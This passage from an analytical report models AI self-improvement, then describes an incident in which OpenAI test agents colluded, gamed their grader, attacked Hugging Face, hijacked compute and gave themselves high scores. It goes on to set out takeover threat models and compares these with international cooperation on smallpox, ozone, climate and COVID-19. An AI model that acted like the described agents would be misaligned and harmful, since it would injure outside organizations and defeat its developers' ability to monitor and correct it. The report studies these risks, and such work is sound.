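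If each doubling of *I* brings *r* doublings of *S*, then each doubling of *S* takes 1/*r* doublings of *I*, which means multiplying *I* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of *S* therefore starts from a total *I* that is 2^(1/*r*) times as large as at the start of the previous doubling, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research.

The AI has also improved in the meantime. Its research effort is proportional to its capability, so it now works twice as fast at every stage of the new doubling. The time needed changes by the extra work divided by the extra speed:

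2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last. The AI does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs about 2.38 times as much research and takes about 1.19 times as long. At *r* = 1, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so each doubling takes as long as the last.

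Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable. If the first one takes six months, the rest follow this schedule:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | About 2 months | Just over 3 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | About 29 months | Just over 12 years |

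With *r* at 1.2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years. That can't happen, because software on a fixed set of chips must eventually reach a limit, and *r* would fall as the software approached it. The model is useful for judging whether progress speeds up or slows down, but much less useful for predicting where it ends.

Estimating *r* requires knowing how quickly software has improved on the same hardware and how quickly cumulative research input has grown. If software doubled six times while input doubled five times, *r* was 1.2 over that period. Input is hard to define because counting only researchers leaves out their experiments, while counting only experiments leaves out the ideas behind them. Researchers also can't simply substitute an AECI score for *S*, because a rise of a given number of points doesn't necessarily mean that capability has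 doubled.

METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but they are redacted, so outsiders can't calculate *r* for the company whose acceleration is best documented. The values of 1.2 and 0.8 above only illustrate what happens on either side of the threshold.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought thinks a runaway is a serious possibility. In his scenario, described in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the innovations that matter most may come from fewer than a hundred top researchers, and a company with AI of similar ability could run thousands or millions of copies. Davidson has suggested that capabilities might then grow a thousandfold in a year. For that to happen in the model above, with *r* at 1.2, the first doubling would have to take only about two months. Other estimates, from interviews with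 AI researchers, put the possible increase in the pace of progress between 2 and 20 times.

Sceptics doubt that millions of artificial researchers could use the same hardware so well. Researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need a lot of compute. Tom's Hardware summarizes Epoch AI's argument that progress in software alone will stall if thinking and compute are complements (more of one is of little use without more of the other). Davidson replies that a shortage of compute might not slow the process until a late stage. AI could, for example, design smaller experiments or choose experiments better, but there must be some limit to how far good judgement can replace testing.

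The model can account for this objection. The original version had research effort doubling whenever capability doubled. If scarce compute holds effort back so that it grows only with the square root of capability, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. With *r* at 1.2, that is about 1.26 times as long, so progress slows down. A runaway would need an *r* above 2. The sceptics can therefore be right to doubt an explosion even if software research still pays off well.

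METR found no evidence at Anthropic of a major bottleneck in compute, data or new methods that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding also does not refute Epoch AI's argument about what would happen if software had to advance without additional compute, because Anthropic has been adding compute all along.

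Another objection is that the feedback may be weak. AI can speed up research by taking over more tasks, but a company can hand over each task only once. Suppose that AI doubles a company's research effort within a year. Progress speeds up immediately, even if *r* is below 1, but after that each doubling takes longer than the last. METR's figure of 1.9 would fit either this pattern or the start of a runaway. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a piece for METR about a new economic model of whether the feedback could sustain itself.

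A better test would be whether the acceleration keeps growing from one model to the next after AI has taken over most of the work. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further, which is one reason it may have underestimated the speed-up. But the acceleration is only about a year old and has been measured in too few models to tell a continuing rise from a one-time increase.

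Some experts have nevertheless changed their forecasts sharply. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi. He now says he was seriously wrong and treats METR's report as strong evidence for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of companies building it within the next year at about one in three. The blog also cites Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. The forecasters know the field well, but their forecasts depend on recent trends continuing. Todd's also assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

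Progress could be dangerously fast even if the sceptics are right about *r*. If automation cut the first doubling to one month and *r* were 0.8, each later doubling would take longer than the one before, so the process would not count as running away. The software would still become a thousand times as capable in about two years, and people would have only one to two months to check each early version before the next arrived.

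## How could one uncontrolled AI system endanger everyone?

A developer with only weeks to check each new version is likely to misjudge one sooner or later. Most such mistakes would do little damage outside the company. To endanger everyone, the harm would have to get out and then outlast people's efforts to stop it, and three paths could lead there. Unauthorized actions by an AI system could spread through networks that many organizations share. AI systems could gain the means to resist correction, and take over. People could also hand over more and more decisions until they could no longer understand or reverse them. (A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, but then some people would still control the AI.)

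Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three possible outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment. In the last, people survive, perhaps even in comfort, but lose all meaningful influence over the future.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence of how such a path might begin comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, and they give a detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

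OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that it used only internally was mainly responsible for the incident that followed.

Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. In the process they discovered other agents and set up a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

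Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. But they assumed a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the grader. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked ruining their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group.

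The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They appear to have wanted information about how the grading worked more than the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it would help the other agents. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never used the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so their original shortcut would have worked without the attack.

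The attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the runs ended at once, including those of every main coordinator the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The agents had also found little that helped them with the grading. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the login credentials involved and learned that they had already been cancelled.

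Besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents hijacked computing space that another company was renting from a cloud provider. OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The intrusion into OpenAI's research systems continued after 13 July. In less than a week, the agents had effectively taken control of parts of those systems and begun giving themselves high scores, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in a lecture covered by El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026).

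OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigators examined and agreed on the questions with them. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse under different circumstances.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, says OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology" (Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). That is a fair description of those few days, but they did not meet the stricter definition of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. Hugging Face was still able to shut the agents out.

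### Which steps have happened

The table sets out the main steps on each path and compares them with the evidence from 2026.

| Path | Step | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread through networks | An AI system takes harmful actions that nobody authorized | Yes |
| | The actions reach other organizations | Yes, a few |
| | The damage multiplies across essential services | No |
| | Repair and recovery fail | No |
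| Takeover | Agents pursue high scores against their developer's wishes | Yes |
| | They gain control of the systems that test or supervise them | Partly, at OpenAI |
| | They treat people as an obstacle and try to end human control | Not in the Hugging Face attack |
| | People and governments fail to stop them | No |
| Gradual handover | People delegate important decisions to AI | Yes |
| | People can no longer judge those decisions for themselves | Early signs |
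| | People have no realistic way to take the decisions back | No |

The largest gap on the network path is between reaching a few organizations and disrupting many. The Hugging Face attack faded when the agents' runs ended, so it seems to have depended on OpenAI's computers. A system that could run on other computers would not have this weakness.

Damage can also multiply through shared software. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, an agent running on Claude tried to slip malicious code into an open-source package during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Many programs may use the same package, so one successful attempt could reach organizations that have never dealt with the AI's developer.

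Even widespread disruption would fall far short of extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt after a severe disaster. Anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. The evidence from Hugging Face has almost no bearing on whether they would.

### Christiano's argument for a takeover

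Christiano helped invent the technique that trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That November he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. Speaking only for himself, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

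In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) thinks AI could fully automate its own development within several months to several years. If this leads to runaway self-improvement, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

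Developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to obtain as much reward as they can. An agent trained this way may learn to pursue high scores for their own sake, and it may then benefit from deceiving people or weakening their control. Punishing agents for cheating doesn't reliably help, because they sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano expects that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without much more robust alignment, and that most people could die.

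Christiano sees the Hugging Face incident as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who republished the lectures, summarizes Christiano's view of the difference, which is that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The investigation supports at least part of this. Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw agents explain why they wanted to falsify their records, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic grader, not a person.

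Christiano worries about what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. If agents had seized control of their own scores, their developers would be the people most likely to take that control back. The agents might therefore prefer the developers to be distracted, or to rely on information the agents had manipulated. El Diario de Sonora describes how the conflict could then grow as the AI takes over its own company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, with each gain making the next easier. Christiano also discussed cyberattacks, manipulation, new kinds of weapons and the seizure of robots, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

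He believes recent progress means such abilities could arrive soon. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now completes about 40%. He also said that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than in the whole previous decade. These gains are striking, but neither measures AI's ability to defeat governments that fight back.

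The danger depends largely on whether a system that had secured its reward would go on to seize anything more. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists several ways this escalation might be avoided. The AI might get its high score and not care about further control, or it might consider the next step too risky. People might also notice the problem while they could still fix it. He still finds escalation plausible, because a system that has compromised its developer may need more power just to protect what it has gained. The Hugging Face agents don't settle the question, because their runs were limited and nobody has published a test of what they would have done with more time and a secure score.

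Even a careful developer might find it hard to stop. Christiano warns that if a company built a very powerful model and withheld it for safety reasons, someone could steal the model or the methods behind it. The danger could then continue at another company, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

### A gradual handover of decisions

People could lose control without any attack. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people first transfer important decisions to AI, then their real influence shrinks, and finally they lose the means of restoring it. The first step is harmless by itself if people can still overrule the AI, replace it or change the arrangement.

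Frontier developers have already taken that step in their own research, and Anthropic has handed most of the routine monitoring of its agents to AI. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also relied on AI to find out what other AI had done. It covered more than a thousand very long transcripts, so Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

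This dependence will probably grow. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, which would force them to use AI to check other AI. He also argues that refusing to use such systems is itself risky when rivals use them. So a company or state might keep delegating to AI even if it would prefer to slow down.

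Some researchers hope to solve the problem by automating alignment research as well. Conitzer considers full automation almost a contradiction in terms, since building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work that people did. They would have to get it right without a clear picture of what could go wrong. He accepts that AI can help with this research, and that some automated alignment work would be better than none if self-improvement went ahead anyway.

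So far, delegation looks reversible. Companies could take work back from AI if they accepted slower progress, although that will get harder if fewer people know how to do the work. The gradual path is both worrying and difficult to test because there may never be an incident to investigate.

### Conitzer's three levels

How serious the danger becomes depends on what self-improvement produces. It might stall and leave AI only somewhat better. Conitzer suggests three levels of outcome if it accelerates instead.

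At the first level, AI is much stronger than today's. It breaks into computers and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through connections that already exist. At the second, it acts in the physical world more directly, for example by running robot factories and building new ones, but people can still understand its reasoning. At the third, it understands the world in ways that people cannot grasp. Conitzer compares people's position to that of a dog, which can have an opinion about dinner but not about whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

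The levels call for different precautions. At the first level, where harm spreads through networks, better cybersecurity would help a great deal. It would help much less against an AI that controlled its own factories. At the third level, even an AI that wanted to consult people could get little useful guidance from them, so the gradual handover might be complete almost at once. Conitzer doesn't claim to know which level is most likely, and he doubts that many people have thought seriously about the question. He would want more clarity before anyone started the process.

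### Reasons for doubt

AI systems are unreliable, which is one reason to doubt the more extreme scenarios. A takeover would require a long series of successes against people trying to prevent it. The Hugging Face agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and some crashed their own machines during experiments. By 13 July they still had no general way to fool the grader.

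The same incident also weakens this objection. Hundreds of unreliable agents shared their results and reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Many could fail as long as some succeeded and told the others. Unreliability also does not protect bystanders, since the attack on Hugging Face was based on a mistake.

Physical limits are a stronger objection. Factories, medical trials and elections do not speed up to match faster thinking, and Anthropic expects such bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people, in a passage that Conitzer quotes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and the danger from biological weapons, but sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3. The Hugging Face incident does not contradict him, because the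 agents acted only on computers, and Christiano described the harm from this and similar events as "very small-scale". Christiano replies that AI could use human allies, robots and existing infrastructure to reach the physical world. That is possible, but it requires several more steps that nobody has observed. Physical limits also offer less protection against cyberattacks, and hardly any against a gradual handover, in which people would do the physical work themselves.

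Sceptics can also point out that Hugging Face shut the agents out within about two days of the break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. If so, a test with reduced safeguards exaggerates the danger from ordinary use.

But a company can have a safeguard and still fail to use it in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs, weeks before the attack, that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The outside investigators also did not check the company's claim about its public products. And the defenders faced a fairly mild opponent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.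 Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

### Probabilities without a track record

Several experts have estimated the probability of such a danger, though their estimates cover different events and periods. The last column converts each estimate into an average yearly risk, 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*), where *p* is the probability over *n* years.

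| Expert and date | Event | Estimate | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 10–20% in 30 years | 0.4–0.7% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 1% |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% in one year | 4% |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 15% in three years | 5.3% |

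Hinton is a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. His figure comes from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic. Christiano's two figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the danger to grow. His yearly figures are much higher than the others partly because they are for loss of control, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

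In the November lectures, Christiano said that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as possible, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the true risk is much lower because developers will not go that fast. On a podcast the same month, he put the risk of losing control within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. This could be consistent with the 4% from September, which is closer to 10% than to 1% when compared by ratio.

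Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed a 10% estimate by Hinton as "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Christiano concedes much of the point, since he has no quantitative model or comparable past events to count, and he says that any number is a subjective opinion. According to Infobae, the tech site Gizmodo remarked that some AI safety organizations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, but thought it cynical to stop there.

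Waiting will not produce a useful track record for judging forecasts of this risk. If one forecast put the risk of catastrophe this year at 4% and another put it at 0.4%, they would give a year without catastrophe probabilities of 96% and 99.6%. Such a year would therefore be only very slight evidence for the lower forecast. A catastrophe would settle the dispute, but too late to help.

Forecasts of the earlier steps are easier to check. Christiano puts the chance that developers will build superintelligence within a year, if they do not slow down, at about one in three, and the coming year will provide evidence about that. He says his most obvious past error was expecting slower progress than occurred, and Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated this year's acceleration. Their record is a reason to take short timelines seriously, but it is little evidence of whether very capable AI would try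 to take over or whether people could stop it.

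## Has humanity united against disease and environmental danger?

No one has ever had to stop an AI takeover, so evidence of how countries respond to a shared danger has to come from other threats. Countries have succeeded together at least twice, by eradicating smallpox and by phasing out the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Their efforts on climate change and COVID-19 achieved much less. The difference seems to depend more on what each country had to give up than on how frightening the danger was.

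### Barrett's types of collective effort

In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett (2007) classifies global public goods by whose effort they require. These goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped pay for them. Some need only a single best effort. For example, if one country deflects an asteroid, every country is safe. Jonathan Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of the book that even in these cases, leaders may hold back in the hope that another capable country will pay.

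Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem because the result depends on the country that does least. One country where polio still circulates can reinfect the others. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions takes an aggregate effort. Only the total matters, so Monaco could do nothing with little effect on the climate, but China could not. Barrett's fourth type is mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do", such as banning dangerous weapons.

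The type makes a large difference to the odds. Suppose that 30 countries of equal size each have a 95% chance of doing their part, independently of one another. A single best effort is almost certain to succeed, since any one of them will do. An aggregate effort gets, on average, 95% of what it needs. But the chance that all 30 do their part, as a weakest-link problem requires, is only:

0.95^30 ≈ 0.21, or about 21%

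The same formula applies to mutual restraint if a single violation is enough to cause the disaster.

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to BioProcess International's *30th Anniversary of Smallpox Eradication*. In 1953 the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed eradicating it, but the member states refused. Science History Institute's *Political Ills* explains that the United States thought the project too expensive and complicated, while the Soviet Union had left the WHO and said nothing. Both countries had very few cases.

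By 1958 the Soviet Union had rejoined the WHO, and its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a ten-year campaign against smallpox. He promised 25 million doses of vaccine to start it, according to the Center for Global Development, a US think tank. The United States began backing the campaign in 1965. The historian Erez Manela links this support to the Vietnam War, which was damaging the country's image in the developing world. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to show his commitment to international cooperation. The WHO began a properly funded campaign in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year.

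The early plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate about 80% of the population. Later, teams concentrated on finding and containing outbreaks. A simple forked needle and a vaccine that needed no cold storage made the work easier. By 1973 only five countries still had the disease. The last naturally occurring case appeared in Somalia on 26 October 1977. After a two-year search for remaining cases, the WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

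The Center for Global Development's *How do we know* puts the cost of eradicating smallpox at $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979. That is less than $12 for each annual smallpox death at the start of the campaign. International donors paid $98 million in total, and the countries that still had the disease paid about $200 million.

The superpowers did not need to trust each other much to cooperate against smallpox. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the Cold War at first prevented cooperation and later encouraged it, because each side wanted to demonstrate its strengths. Both also wanted to stop travellers from bringing the disease back. Neither had much to gain from letting smallpox persist in poorer countries, so they had little reason to cheat.

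CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. Smallpox was easier to eradicate partly because it infects only people and nearly always causes a visible rash. A weakest-link problem is much easier to solve when everyone can see where the disease is still spreading. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so health workers can easily miss an outbreak.

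### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Every country has since ratified it, which is rare for a treaty, according to Longterm Wiki.

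The obstacle was a collective action problem. A country that kept using CFCs would save money and still enjoy the protection that others paid for. Barrett (1999) noted that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once fail to achieve the common good when there is no authority over them. No world government could force countries to stop using CFCs, so the negotiators changed the payoffs by having members restrict trade with non-members once enough countries had signed.

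A simple calculation shows why this can work. Let *c* be what a country saves by staying out, *t* what it loses in trade for each country that has joined, and *m* the number of members. Staying out pays only as long as:

*c* > *t* × *m*

If *c* is 10 and *t* is 0.2, staying out is no longer worthwhile once 50 countries have joined, and it becomes a worse choice with each further member. If giving up the pollutant cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 500 members, but there are only about 200 countries. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why trade measures of a given strength work only if compliance is fairly cheap. Giving up CFCs was fairly cheap because good substitutes were available at a modest price.

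Poorer countries could least afford new equipment. They joined because the Protocol gives them later deadlines and a Multilateral Fund helps them pay for the switch. The fund is still small by the standards of international finance. A document for a July 2026 meeting of the treaty's members, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), cites estimates of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for 2027–2029. At the same meeting, an official warned that members might have to vote on a committee seat, which would be their first failure to reach consensus in the Protocol's roughly 40-year history.

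The ozone layer is recovering. The wiki article *Montreal Protocol* says it should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. The size of the Antarctic hole varies from year to year, but in 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) credits the phase-out with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer and cataracts in the United States alone.

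Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases. IGSD, which campaigns for faster climate action, expects products entering the market by 2050 to contain such gases equivalent to 61 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is slightly more than the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, though better handling could keep much of the gas out of the air. The treaty's members have since agreed to cut these gases too.

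### Climate agreements

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had a much weaker design. Its emission limits applied to only 38 wealthy countries. More than 150 others could enjoy the benefits without making cuts, and the 38 had no assurance that their efforts would be enough. Barrett attributes the protocol's failure to this design. Anomaly finds that plausible but incomplete, since it doesn't explain why governments wrote the two treaties so differently. He points to the much higher cost of replacing fossil fuels, and to political pressure from energy companies that stood to lose business. Poorer countries would also have had to spend more of their income on energy to solve a problem they had done little to cause.

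The Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted almost every country by letting each set its own target. Its members agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but a country that promises too little faces no penalty. According to UNEP's latest assessment, summarized in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), global emissions would have to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035 to keep the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible. If every country kept its current pledges, they would fall by 11% to 15%.

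Emissions in 2025 were about 58.4 billion tonnes, almost the same as the year before. UNEP expects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, and still 2.6°C if countries fully meet their pledges.

Members of the Paris Agreement cannot stop a country from leaving. The United States left for the second time on 27 January 2026. The Independent's *Trump officially pulls US out of landmark Paris climate agreement* reports that the only other countries outside the agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen. In February 2027, the United States will also become the first country to leave the 1992 convention on which the agreement is based, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

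An effort that depends on countries' combined contributions can survive a departure like the US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, but it is weakened. The research group Climate Action Tracker estimates that the withdrawal will add 0.1°C to global warming, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026).

The yearly climate summits are more fragile because they work by consensus. At the 2025 summit in Brazil, the European Union wanted the final deal to mention the move away from fossil fuels, but Arab states resisted. Sunday Times' *Agreement on climate finance boost secured at COP30* (2025) reports that the compromise promised poorer countries more money but did not mention fossil fuels. Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports that a year later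 in Antalya, Türkiye, the EU and several other countries rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels, while Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of naming them. The summit ended on 22 November 2026, the first since Copenhagen in 2009 to end without an overall agreement.

It is less clear who was to blame. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources close to the Turkish presidency, who said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. In any case, cutting emissions is an aggregate-effort problem, but the consensus rule had turned the talks into a weakest-link negotiation, in which any determined group could block a joint statement. Countries that wanted to cut emissions could still do so.

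Climate diplomacy has only partly failed. Cooperation between countries has made the problem smaller, though it is nowhere near enough to solve it. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that the Antalya summit adopted 46 decisions on narrower subjects, including rules for carbon markets and support for poorer countries. UNEP also credits the Paris Agreement with lowering projections of future warming, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

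### COVID-19

The pandemic combined several of Barrett's types. Inventing a vaccine took a single best effort, and several teams managed it within a year. Containing the virus was closer to a weakest-link problem, because new variants could arise wherever it kept spreading. Cooperation broke down over who would get the vaccine first.

Rich countries ordered doses from several manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and some reserved enough for several times their population. This was a sensible precaution for each country, but it left few doses for others once production began. In April 2021 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that almost one in four people in high-income countries had received a vaccine, compared with fewer than one in 500 in low-income countries.

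The WHO and its partners had set up COVAX to prevent this by pooling orders and sharing out the doses. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it reached its first billion only in mid-January 2022. Rich buyers had secured doses first. COVAX also relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India restricted exports when infections surged there. When COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses, many of them too late for the worst of the pandemic.

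Governments then tried to agree on rules for the next pandemic. The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left the hardest part for an annex. The annex would require countries to quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and would give them fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

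According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want companies to be able to use pathogens' genetic data anonymously. Poorer countries would then have to hand over the data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines made from it. Their distrust is understandable after COVAX. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, gives May 2027 as the new target. Meanwhile, the United States has left the WHO.

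### Comparing the four cases

| | Smallpox | Ozone | Climate | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | A distinctive rash and about two million deaths a year | A measurable hole, with most of the harm to health still to come | Widespread, but gradual and uneven | Sudden and almost everywhere |
| Cost of acting | About $23 million a year | Low, thanks to substitutes | High, because economies run on fossil fuels | High, with vaccine scarce at first |
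| Who gained by defecting | Almost nobody | Countries that kept using CFCs, until trade measures removed the gain | Fossil fuel producers, and countries that avoided the cost of cutting emissions | Countries that secured doses for themselves first |
| Ease of checking | Fairly easy, once teams searched for cases | Fairly easy, through production and trade records | Mixed, since countries report their own emissions | Hard for early outbreaks, easier for vaccine deliveries |
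| Time available | Decades | Decades | Decades, much of them now gone | Weeks to months |

How visible the harm was does not explain which efforts succeeded. COVID-19 was the most obvious danger of the four, and countries still competed for vaccine doses. Having plenty of time was not enough either, since governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and emissions are still near their record level.

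The cost of acting and the gain from refusing to act fit the results better. Acting against smallpox and CFCs cost little compared with the harm. A country that refused gained little, either because there was little to gain in the first place or because members of the CFC treaty made refusal expensive. Countries could also check fairly well what was happening elsewhere. In both cases, outside money helped the countries that would have found it hardest to act.

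Four cases can't prove that these features caused the success. Anyone choosing famous examples already knows how they ended, and here the features mostly occur together, so we can't tell which mattered most. Success may also have lowered the cost, because manufacturers had good reason to develop better substitutes once they knew that CFCs were on the way out. The six other eradication campaigns pursued a similar goal without reaching it. In laboratory games about shared risk, researchers can at least change one feature at a time, though the stakes are much lower.

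### Which type is self-improving AI?

Barrett's book is much older than today's AI boom, but different parts of the AI problem fall under different types in it. Finding a reliable method of alignment could be a single best effort. If one laboratory found and published such a method, every developer could use it, but some might choose not to if it slowed them down.

Preventing anyone from running a powerful self-improving system without human checks is a case of mutual restraint. If one such system could endanger everyone, it is also as demanding as a weakest-link problem. But the weak links in the smallpox campaign were mostly poor countries that wanted to be rid of the disease and lacked the means, so donors could help with vaccine and money. With AI, the weak link could be one of the world's richest companies, which might expect to profit from going ahead. Agreements on nuclear and biological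 weapons are therefore closer parallels.

How hard restraint would be depends on how many parties could build such a system. If only one could, it could prevent the danger by its own decision. Suppose instead that several could, and that each has a 2% chance per year of losing control of one, independently of the others. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one loss of control in a year is 1 − 0.98^*n*:

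| Developers able to build it | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | About 6% |
| 30 | About 45% |

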